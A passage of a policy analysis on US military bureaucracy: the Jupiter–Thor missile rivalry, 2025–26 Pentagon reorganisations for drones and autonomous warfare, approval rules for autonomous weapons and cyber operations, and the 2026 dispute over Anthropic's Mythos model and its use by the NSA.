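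Both teams moved fast. The Air Force had a contract with Douglas Aircraft before the end of the year, and in February 1956 the Army opened a missile agency in Alabama around Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers. The Navy was wary of keeping liquid-fuelled rockets on ships, so it left the joint program with the Army at the end of 1956 to develop Polaris, a solid-fuelled missile for submarines.

In November 1956 Wilson tried to settle who would operate the missiles by giving the Air Force all land-based missiles of this range and limiting the Army to ranges of about 200 miles. He did not cancel Jupiter, though, so the Army went on developing a missile that only another service could use. Army officers kept fighting the decision. Colonel John Nickerson, who worked on the programme, sent outsiders a paper that attacked the decision and contained secret material, and the Army court-martialled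 him in 1957.

The tests then made it harder to drop Jupiter. It first succeeded on May 31, 1957, on its third flight. Thor failed four times in a row that year and did not succeed until September 20. In August Wilson asked a small committee, which included the heads of both programmes, to choose one missile. The committee had not chosen when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on October 4. On November 27 Neil McElroy, the new defense secretary, ordered both missiles into production.

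The first Thor reached Britain in the late summer of 1958, less than three years after Wilson's decision. The United States eventually stationed 60 Thors there, 30 Jupiters in Italy and 15 in Turkey. By the time the missiles in Turkey were ready, around 1962, the United States had intercontinental missiles and Polaris submarines. The Jupiters stood in the open and took a long time to prepare for launch. President Kennedy privately agreed to remove them to help settle the Cuban missile crisis, and they were gone by April 1963.

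The duplication did some good. Jupiter was a fallback while Thor kept blowing up. The Army's engineers also proved that a nose cone could survive the heat of re-entry if its outer layer burned away. Thor relied on a heavy metal shield, but later American missiles used the burn-away method. It is less clear that rivalry made the missiles arrive sooner. Eisenhower had given both programmes the highest national priority, and fear of the Soviet Union would have driven a single one hard too.

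Rivalry explains more about why nobody stopped the second missile than about why Wilson approved it in 1955. Uncertainty about which design would work is a fair defence of his decision, but that defence was much weaker by late September 1957, after both missiles had flown. Sputnik gave McElroy a reason to buy anything that worked, but buying both also spared him from telling one service and its supporters in Congress that they had lost.

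### Small offices that go around the services

The Pentagon's work on AI and autonomy has relied heavily on new bodies outside the services. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, a small team better known as Project Maven. The military was recording far more drone video than its analysts could watch, and the team's first task was to get software that could pick out people and vehicles in it. Units fighting Islamic State were using the software by December, about eight months later, which was far faster than the usual pace Imbrie described.

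Maven's software advised analysts, so it was not an autonomous weapon. This partly explains why it was fielded quickly. No service lost a mission to it, and the analysts who watched video all day had little reason to defend that task. The Pentagon also found Maven a permanent owner. In 2022 it decided to transfer most of the project to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which specialises in analysing images.

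Replicator was harder, because units would have to store, maintain and fire what it bought. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, ran the programme, which fell far short of the thousands of drones it had promised. According to Puresource News, an obscure outlet, the Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and folded it into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The outlet blamed uneven funding, the lack of a permanent home, and drones that had persistent technical faults and worked poorly with existing command systems. The first two causes fit what Steckler found, but an office with a secure budget could still have bought bad drones.

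Hegseth had tried the opposite approach in July 2025. He ordered the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each to form units to spread the use of small drones and to set up their own independent offices for buying them, according to *Hegseth calls for extensive reforms to Pentagon drone-buying practices*. Some of the duplication that officials complained about in 2026 therefore came from the services following this order, not from rivalry between them.

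### Asking for $54.6 billion

In the spring of 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for DAWG in the 2027 fiscal year, up from about $225 million. The Cipher Brief pointed out that this was more than the $52.8 billion request for the entire Marine Corps. Inside Government Contracts put the total across all budget lines for drones and defences against them at about $74 billion.

Only about $1 billion for DAWG was in the regular budget. The other $53 billion or so depended on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* that Congress had not approved one, and in *'A terrible risk'* that members of the Senate committee that controls spending doubted it would. President Trump urged Republicans to pass a $350 billion bill immediately, but MeriTalk found senior Republicans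 sceptical of using reconciliation.

A request this large also gave every service a reason to show that it already had people, offices and plans for autonomous systems, so that it would get some of the money. That incentive existed whether or not the bill passed, and an agency can respond to it by reorganising long before it fields anything.

### One manager for almost everything

On June 29, 2026, Hegseth put one official in charge of most drones at the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. Under his memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), the official reports to Stephen Feinberg, the deputy secretary, and only Feinberg and Hegseth have more authority over buying unmanned systems.

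| Matter | What the manager may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Direct work on smaller drones, ground vehicles, most surface vessels, swarming software and defences against drones | Existing major programmes stay out, and so does the Navy's medium surface vessel |
| Buying | Approve a programme's move from one stage to the next, and direct the services' contracting offices | Hegseth or Feinberg may hand approval back to a service |
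| Budgets | Order changes to what the services request for drones | The manager must coordinate with the service's secretary, and Feinberg settles disputes |
| Fielding | Decide when a system is ready for mass production, or halt its fielding | The power to halt fielding extends only as far as the law allows |
| Staff | Take control of people elsewhere who work on drones, and contribute to their performance reviews | Their own organisations keep administrative responsibility for them |
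| Congress | Lead talks with Congress about drone programmes in the portfolio | The department's congressional staff take part in arranging them |
| Combat | Nothing | Commanders keep control of how forces use the weapons |

The manager has much stronger powers than Replicator had. Replicator borrowed money from the services, while the manager can tell them what to ask for and how to spend it. The heads of the services must also now coordinate with the manager before they discuss drone programmes in the portfolio with Congress, which makes it harder for a service that loses an argument inside the Pentagon to win it in Congress. That rule would also have mattered in the 1950s.

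The exceptions favoured the services' most expensive aircraft. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026) listed the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed wingman for Air Force fighters, among the systems outside the manager's authority. This looks like the result of bargaining, since the Air Force would have fought hardest for that aircraft. It may also have been exempted because the programme was far along and changing its management would have caused delay. Breaking Defense could not say what would happen to the services' existing offices, and nobody yet held the job of manager.

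A single manager who can halt the fielding of any drone in the portfolio can also slow fielding, because every programme then needs one more approval. But the same manager is also responsible for delivering drones quickly, and so has a reason to judge their readiness leniently.

Five weeks later the Department of the Navy (2026) created its own manager for robotic and autonomous systems. In its announcement, the department blamed years of fragmented buying for slow deliveries and confusion among suppliers, and promised that the new office would work with Hegseth's. The new office may make that easier by giving the central manager a single person to call in a large department. It also gives the Navy an organised group of officials who will argue for keeping its programmes under Navy control.

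### A command of their own

Hegseth told Congress in April that he would soon create a command for autonomous warfare inside an existing one, which requires only the defense secretary's approval (DefenseScoop, 2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would allow, but not require, a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems under a four-star general. Congressional officials said Ukraine's example was part of the inspiration, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

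On September 30, in a speech at Quantico, Virginia, Hegseth announced the larger version, Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A combatant command directs forces from all the services, usually for a region or a type of operation, while the services recruit, train and equip those forces. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities" as well, and to "fuse procurement with operations" (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), so that the people who use the drones would also help buy them.

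Special Operations Command is a precedent. Congress created it in 1987, after the services had neglected commando forces for years, and gave it its own budget line and the power to buy specialised equipment. The command has lasted, and a comparison with Replicator suggests that the budget line is a large part of the reason.

AutoWarCom does not have one yet. Hegseth set up a temporary team, Project Agincourt, to prepare the command over a year. Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads it with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. In a memo of November 30, which Vincent (2026) described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the two set these dates:

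- December 4, 2026: send guidance to the armed forces and instruct the services on career fields for robotics.
- December 31, 2026: consult Congress about the command's powers to buy weapons and act like a service.
- January 7, 2027: send the president a nominee for commander.
- October 1, 2027: reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can start doing its job.

A new unified command of this kind needs legislation, according to Vincent. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This would let the work continue, but the command could lose those powers under the next secretary, a risk that officers would probably consider when deciding whether to build a career in drones.

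The command's funding is also doubtful. Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up funds are meant to come from the reconciliation bill. The gap between the command's formal powers and its likely resources is wider than it was for Replicator, which could at least use the services' contracts.

### What the services did next

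The Army responded to the speech within a day. On October 1 Adam Telle, its acting secretary, ordered the creation of Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, along with a new executive for buying autonomous systems and units built around those systems in at least six parts of the Army, including aviation and armour. Telle said Hegseth had made clear that the department was "done with the bureaucratic inertia holding back modernization" (Demarest 2026, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*).

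Two weeks later Hegseth said that every service would set up a component command, its own headquarters for the forces it contributes to AutoWarCom (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Components are normal for combatant commands, so they are weak evidence of resistance. But they mean that the services will keep most of the people, who will still depend on their own service for promotion.

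The Pentagon also reorganized existing bodies. In June the head of DAWG came under the new portfolio manager. By mid-October a new Task Force Autonomous Warfare inside Special Operations Command had absorbed the group, according to *Hegseth Pushes Autonomy and Defense Investment at AUSA 2026* (2026). The same week the military introduced another drone unit, Task Force Easy, to adapt drone technology faster than an enemy can (Vincent 2026, *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy*). A company trying to sell the Pentagon a small autonomous drone that autumn might reasonably have been unsure whether to approach the portfolio manager, Task Force Autonomous Warfare, Project Agincourt, the Army's autonomy executive or the Navy's manager.

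The services may have set up drone offices simply because they were ordered to take drones seriously. The Army's memo was detailed enough that somebody had probably drafted much of it before the speech. The Army may have known what was coming and wanted to help, or it may have wanted its own command in place before the joint one could claim responsibility for drones. The services' later behaviour should help distinguish these motives. If they are cooperating, they should give up programmes when the central bodies ask for them, but if they are trying to keep control of drones, they should hold on to their programmes and seek exceptions like the one for the Air Force's wingman.

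### One owner or several

The Washington Times (2026) reported that critics called the Pentagon's drone programmes too scattered when the Senate committee proposed a command. The argument for putting one organisation in charge is strongest for features that all drones must share. If the Army's drones can't exchange data with the Navy's, a commander can't use them in one swarm, and no service has much reason to pay to change first. A single buyer can also place orders large enough to justify new factories.

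A separate body may help people as well as equipment. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called in 2025 for a Digital Command with its own corps of specialists (Waterman 2025, *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command*). Rosen's point about routes to high rank applies here, since AutoWarCom would have a four-star post at the top. Ambitious young drone specialists would judge their prospects differently if that post went to a fighter pilot or submariner on a last assignment than if it went to a commander who had spent years with drones.

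The scholars who favour rivalry mostly studied Cold War missile programmes. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1961 that competition between the services strengthened civilian control, because the services spent their energy fighting one another and civilians could choose among them. Owen Cote, in a 1996 dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, credited rivalry with the Air Force for pushing the Navy to develop Polaris. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol on November 15, 1960, about four years after the Navy left the Jupiter programme. Polaris was a much better weapon than either of the missiles the Navy had left to the other services, because an enemy could not easily find the submarine. If one service had owned all missiles in 1955, it might well have been the Air Force, which would have had little reason to put them in submarines.

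Rivalry also exposes faults. The Army had a strong incentive to tell Wilson what was wrong with Thor. If only one agency owns autonomous drones, it will know their weaknesses best and have the most to lose by admitting them.

This case is stronger for small drones in one way, because a second design for a cheap drone costs little, while a second missile programme in 1955 cost a fortune. Nobody yet knows which drone designs will keep working as enemies learn to jam or shoot them down. It therefore seems sensible for one office to set the radio and software standards and for several teams to compete to build to them. Hegseth's plans include some of this. The portfolio manager sets common technical standards, and Project Agincourt's leaders want frontline units to decide what to buy and spend the money, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command*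 (2026). They want to judge the results by how quickly a unit with a problem gets a solution that works at scale. This is a better measure than the number of offices or contracts, though units that make their own choices may buy drones that cannot communicate with each other.

Somebody still has to pick a winner when designs compete. Wilson found it very hard to choose between two missiles, and McElroy avoided the choice by buying both. Under the June memo, Feinberg settles budget disputes between the manager and the services. His first serious test will come when two services have working drones and there is money for only one.

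## Approval rules for autonomous weapons and cyber operations

A service that has the money for an autonomous weapon still needs other officials' consent to develop and field it. In the United States the main rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and Kathleen Hicks approved the current one in January 2023. The directive sends some weapons through a senior review, in which three high officials must agree before formal development and three must agree before fielding. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that had never appeared in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's 2022 commentary *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but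 Confusion Remains Widespread*.

### The senior review

| Stage | Who must approve | Some of what they check |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design leaves room for human judgment. The weapon will break off, or ask an operator, if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. There is a test plan and a preliminary legal review. |
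| Before fielding | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Tests under realistic conditions show how well the weapon works. Engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators have training, and lawyers have finished their review. |

The armed services propose the weapons but have no vote on them. A working group prepares each review. Its members come from ten offices, including the Pentagon's lawyers, its testers and several parts of the Joint Staff. A weapon that has passed review must be reviewed again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially.

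Four kinds of weapon do not need the review:

- weapons with no autonomous mode, which attack only what an operator has selected
- defensive weapons that an operator supervises and that protect bases or crewed vehicles by shooting at equipment, such as incoming missiles, when an attack is very fast or very large
- supervised weapons that defend drones in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

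The directive also does not apply to mines or cyber capabilities, so these officials never review AI hacking agents. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive (DefenseScoop, 2023).

Whether a weapon needs review can depend on how a unit intends to use it. If an operator selects a specific column of tanks and the drone chooses when to strike, the drone is semi-autonomous and exempt. If the operator sends it to find any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, though the software may be nearly the same. A programme office can therefore avoid the review by specifying the narrower use in its paperwork. It must document the exemption, and commanders may not later use the weapon more broadly without approval. The working group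 can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when the organisation developing it asks.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. A service that wants a waiver therefore needs one of those officials to request it. The deputy secretary also supervises the new drone portfolio manager, and so has a reason to want drones delivered quickly.

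Outsiders know very little about how the review works in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the Pentagon had granted waivers. Programme offices may also have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions, in which case the review would have influenced weapons that never went through it. After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

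The central standard is vague too. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version explains what level is appropriate or who decides. It also objected that the revision had replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". The vagueness is useful inside the Pentagon because offices that disagree about how much autonomy is acceptable can all agree to the same wording, though they then argue again over each weapon.

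### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI while competitors fielded autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. It also tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can switch off or restrict an AI system the military depends on, a response to the kind of conditions Anthropic had set.

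The order calls for rigorous testing and for AI that people can monitor and correct. But it also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with the guidance attached to it, which had barred agencies from taking people out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

Democrats in Congress worried about what a fast rewrite would remove. Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth in a June 12 letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it fielded weapons sooner, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* came out about a week later. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology would be outdated within six months and had to account for what adversaries were doing. Horowitz was less worried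 about the rewrite than Gallego was, and trusted the military to want weapons that work.

The directive sets out how officials may approve weapons that attack without a human operator in the loop, so a Pentagon official was wrong, or at least very loose, in assuring NOTUS that under it an operator "has always been in the loop". If the department believed this claim, it should expect that rewriting the directive to require an operator would change little, but there is no sign that anyone in the Pentagon has proposed doing so.

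It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September 3 deadline. Defense News' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), published on September 16, still gives the 2023 directive as the rule. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), published a week later, describes the directive's review before development and fielding as current practice. The 2023 version was therefore probably still in force that autumn, and the update was either late or not public.

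The yearly review may matter as much as the first rewrite. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. The 2012 version lasted about ten years, and an office that lost the argument over its limits had to accept them for that long. Under an annual review, an office that loses can try again the next year, whether it wants more limits or fewer.

### The Senate committee's rules

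Five days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which includes its own rules for autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would write the existing senior review into law. It would also specify some of what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The bill would ban the use of AI for decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but not its use in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had wanted to ban.

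The amendment mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and borrows from one by Senator Mark Kelly. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), Kelly wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force as military use of AI spreads. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language into its draft, which also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. The draft leaves open what should happen when speed and supervision conflict.

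If the review were written into law, removing it would take a new vote in Congress, whereas a deputy secretary can replace the current directive. Applying the rules would still take people, and the committee gives much of the testing work to the Pentagon's operational test office, which lost most of its staff in 2025 and whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. It also covers the Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent reported that the command's planners were still waiting for legislation as of November 30, so the committee's rules on autonomous weapons were probably still a proposal at the start of December.

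### Who may approve a cyber operation

Approval for cyber operations depends less on the tool than on who uses it and for what. Presidential Policy Directive 20, which President Obama issued in secret in October 2012 and Edward Snowden leaked the following year, required the president's personal approval for operations likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage or retaliation. Officials from several agencies had to review these proposals first.

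*Cyber Civil-Military Relations* (Jensen and Work, 2018) describes the agencies' competing interests. Intelligence officers who have secretly entered a network want to keep reading it, and an attack may reveal their presence. Military officers want to stop the enemy from using the network. Diplomats worry about the country whose servers lie in between, and law enforcement may have an investigation to protect. Much of the work was deconfliction, or checking that one agency's operation does not interfere with another's, and officials complained that this slowed or stalled operations. According to Jensen and Work, there was no clear referee for working-level disputes, and major agencies often tried to pursue their aims through other procedures, under separate legal authorities.

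In August 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with a classified order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. John Bolton, the national security adviser, championed the change, and military officers had long wanted it. Keith Alexander, a retired general who had led the NSA and Cyber Command, complained that the country lacked clear rules of engagement for offensive operations. The new order allowed authority to approve operations to be delegated to lower levels in advance. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that it let the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations. Press accounts in 2018 had described a broader delegation, under which Cyber Command could attack without high-level approval or discussion among agencies. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell how broad the delegation is.

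The Biden administration reviewed the order. CyberScoop reported in 2022 that the State Department wanted more say, particularly over operations that passed through third countries' networks, but that the Pentagon would keep most of its authority. Delegation thus continued after the presidency changed parties, which suggests that support for it extended beyond Bolton and the officers who had first asked for it.

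The CIA has a separate approval route for cyber operations. Yahoo News reported in 2020 that Trump had signed a secret authorisation in 2018 that let the agency carry out covert cyber operations without White House approval for each one. Former officials said it also loosened limits on damaging infrastructure and publishing stolen documents, and that the agency had carried out at least a dozen operations on its wish list. Some worried about the loss of oversight.

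These approval routes rest on a legal split between Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces, and Title 50, which covers intelligence. A covert action is an operation meant to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. It requires a written presidential finding and a report to the intelligence committees in Congress. Traditional military activities are exempt from these requirements, and the armed forces answer mainly to the armed services committees. In 2018 Congress declared that secret military cyber operations can count as traditional military activities. Since then, a Cyber Command team and a CIA team could plan the same intrusion and need permission from different people.

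When officials approve an AI hacking agent's mission in advance, they are approving choices that nobody has described yet. People carrying out an intrusion pause between steps and can ask a lawyer or a superior about something unexpected, but an agent may take dozens of steps in that time.

In *Operational Decision-Making for Cyber Operations* (2020), Max Smeets and J.D. Work tried to apply Allison's three models to such decisions. For a cyber attack, an analyst using the rational actor model would ask whether the effect was worth losing access to the network, while an analyst of routines would look at which tools and accesses the unit already had. The US rules suggest that the best model may change when the rules do. Under the 2012 directive, several agencies had to agree, which fits Hoyt's conditions for bureaucratic politics fairly well. Once the president delegates approval to one department,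 bargaining among agencies explains less about each operation and that department's routines explain more, though bargaining still helps explain how the department won the authority. These explanations are hard to test because the orders and nearly all the operations are secret.

### An illustration of vetoes and routes

The following numbers are invented to show how the number of reviewers and routes affects approval. Suppose five reviewers must all consent to a proposal, and each consents with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The proposal passes with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Now suppose its sponsor can try three independent routes of this kind. The proposal fails only if all three refuse, so it passes with probability 1 − (1 − 0.33)³, or about 70 per cent.

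The reviewers above cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one. If they can, imperfectly, the results look like this:

| Proposal | Chance that each reviewer consents | Passes on one route | Passes on at least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers cannot judge its quality | 0.8 | 33% | 70% |
| Sound | 0.9 | 59% | 93% |
| Unsound | 0.6 | 8% | 22% |

The table supports both complaints about delay and fears of mistakes. With one approval route, reviewers stop nearly all unsound proposals but also about four in ten sound ones. Three routes let through almost every sound proposal, but also nearly three times as many unsound ones as one route does.

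The arithmetic leaves out consultation among reviewers. If all five always reached the same opinion, a proposal would pass 80 per cent of the time on a single route. Officials on one route may also hear that another has refused, and a sponsor may revise the proposal after a refusal or win a reviewer's consent by conceding something else. Some routes are harder to use than others. A Cyber Command officer whose plan fails would have to persuade the CIA to take it up before it could be resubmitted as a covert action. Treating the three routes as fully independent therefore gives an upper limit for a sponsor with three options, and 70 per cent is probably too high.

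### What reviews cost and what they catch

The argument that reviews cause harmful delay is strongest for software that changes often. Wood and Hamilton note that a weapon's AI model works better after retraining on recent data from the current war, but testing one version can take longer than building the next. If review comes only at the end, a defect also forces engineers to redo every version they have built on top of it. Jensen and Work see a similar problem in cyber operations, where they think the 2012 process probably left the government with fewer options in a fast crisis.

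Hegseth has tried to discourage officials from delaying approvals. A memo of November 5, 2026, told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates defences against drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). This addresses a real imbalance, because officials may have to answer for approving a bad weapon, while few people notice the harm when a good one never arrives. It could also push reviewers to approve requests they have doubts about.

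The same memo changed who handles legal reviews. An earlier version gave a role to a deputy general counsel attached to the new drone portfolio manager, and that lawyer would also have helped coordinate fielding reviews. The corrected copy removed the lawyer and sent completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon did not explain the change. It could have resulted from a dispute over who reviews what, or it could simply have corrected a drafting mistake.

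Defenders of reviews argue that AI weapons fail in ways that are hard for their users to notice. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly over Russia or Germany and give no warning that it was wrong. In its April 2026 paper, the group also argues for setting limits before a weapon is fielded, because a weapon gains supporters once money flows to it and forces come to rely on it, as happened with the Jupiter missile.

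The group wants a law that gives a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for fast defensive systems and waivers for commanders. Five seconds would stop the most extreme cases, but it is hardly long enough to question the choice of target. At a congressional hearing in September, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

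Some errors also fall outside the scope of these reviews. Early in the war with Iran, American forces struck a girls' school that they had listed as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. A weapon review under Directive 3000.09 would not have caught this, because the directive covers how a weapon behaves, not how staff maintain target lists. Nobody outside the Pentagon can show what the senior review has caught or how many months of delay it has caused, because the department will not discuss individual cases. Both sides therefore argue mostly from how such reviews ought to work.

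Some proposals would keep the checks but move them earlier. Wood and Hamilton would place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies while engineers are still designing the weapon. This would save rework, although a company could ignore the advice, and an adviser who had helped to shape a weapon might be slow to find fault with it. For cyber operations, Jensen and Work propose that agencies agree on a set of responses before a crisis, so that a president can safely delegate their use. In their scenario, Russia hacks American infrastructure while holding a large military exercise. A military command acting alone might assume the worst and attack Russian command systems. Under a plan the agencies had already approved, Cyber Command could respond at once with older tools whose exposure would not endanger spying operations, while diplomats protested and the Treasury threatened sanctions.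 The agencies would still have to bargain, but they would do so before the intrusion, when delay does much less harm.

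## How US agencies took up AI for hacking in 2026

For much of 2026, American agencies argued about which AI tools they could have, a question that officials reviewing a cyber operation usually treat as settled. The sharpest dispute concerned Anthropic's Mythos, which the NSA used from the spring while its parent, the Defense Department, was removing the company's products from nearly everything else it ran.

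### The contract dispute

The fullest account is a New York Times article from August, which also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. Much of it relies on unnamed officials. Senior Pentagon officials told the Times that Anthropic had presented 25 pages of restrictions on how the military could use its Claude model. Several months of argument reduced these to two.

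At a Pentagon meeting in February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to promise that the military would not use the company's products for domestic surveillance of Americans or to make fully autonomous weapons that humans did not ultimately control. Hegseth replied that Raytheon does not tell the military how to use its missiles, and that such decisions belong to government officials. Amodei would not drop the conditions, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk".

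The Pentagon argues that voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but have no say over a company's board. It also argues that a commander cannot safely plan around software whose maker might object halfway through a campaign. Anthropic denies that it would abandon the military when needed, according to Axios. In May, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, added that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely so heavily on one AI supplier.

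Anthropic's defenders can answer that the two restrictions left nearly every military use open. A missile does roughly one thing, which its buyer can test, while a general-purpose model may behave in ways that neither side has foreseen, so its maker has some reason to limit the uses it will support. A buyer who dislikes a seller's terms can go elsewhere, but the designation also put pressure on the Pentagon's other suppliers to drop Anthropic. The two sides disagree about whether a limit on use is an ordinary term of sale or a claim to share in command.

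Neither restriction covered breaking into foreign computer networks. The company could therefore refuse to help build autonomous weapons and still supply the NSA with an AI hacking tool.

### From a ban to an "experiment"

Anthropic announced Mythos in April, about two months after the February meeting. "Panic set in", a former official told the Times, because the Pentagon had just barred itself from using what might be the most powerful cyberweapon yet. Axios reported that the NSA was using the model anyway, and one of its sources said other parts of the Defense Department were too. After Amodei met with senior administration officials that month, the sources expected the next talks to be about departments other than the Pentagon.

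In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to adapt the model and support its use. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relayed the story. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. The Decoder added that the ban did not apply to the NSA's supply of Mythos. If so, the agency was using an exemption rather than defying Hegseth, but it is not publicly known who granted it or when.

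Other agencies also wanted the model. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on June 10 that the White House was giving them no guidance. At about that time, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, got full access, according to unnamed sources in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA had no clear guidance either.

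By June 24, parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5, a later version, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The most likely cause is an export-control order that required Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and another model for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper, the order in practice disabled the models for every customer. The government lifted the ban on foreigners two weeks later without a public explanation. The supply-chain dispute was still going on, so it may also have contributed to the NSA's loss of access.

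In mid-July the Air Force ordered many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their software for weapons and control systems by September 1, or risk losing all their business with the Pentagon. Within a month it told them to "stand by", in a message seen by Times reporters. The Air Force warned that its guidance could change again depending on the outcome of litigation. An unnamed Pentagon official said the pause was temporary and the order to purge Anthropic was absolute.

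The Times also reported in August that the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. Unnamed officials said the agency was testing the military's own defences and looking for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Senior NSA officials had argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to detect and patch flaws in the Pentagon's systems. A recently departed official said ending the use of Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

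The word "experimental" suggested that the NSA was testing Mythos, and Hegseth could more easily tolerate a test of a banned product than its routine use. The Financial Times, however, described the agency as using Mythos in operations, which would count as fielding. The public accounts do not establish which description was right, or how many steps of an intrusion Mythos carried out without an operator. It may have been an AI hacking agent in the full sense, or a very good assistant to human hackers.

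Elsewhere in the department, the ban largely took effect. Unnamed officials told the Times that close to 100 per cent of the military systems that had used Claude had switched to other models, and that the Maven targeting software no longer used Anthropic's tools. The officials had an interest in making the break look complete. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the last of the classified work had not yet moved.

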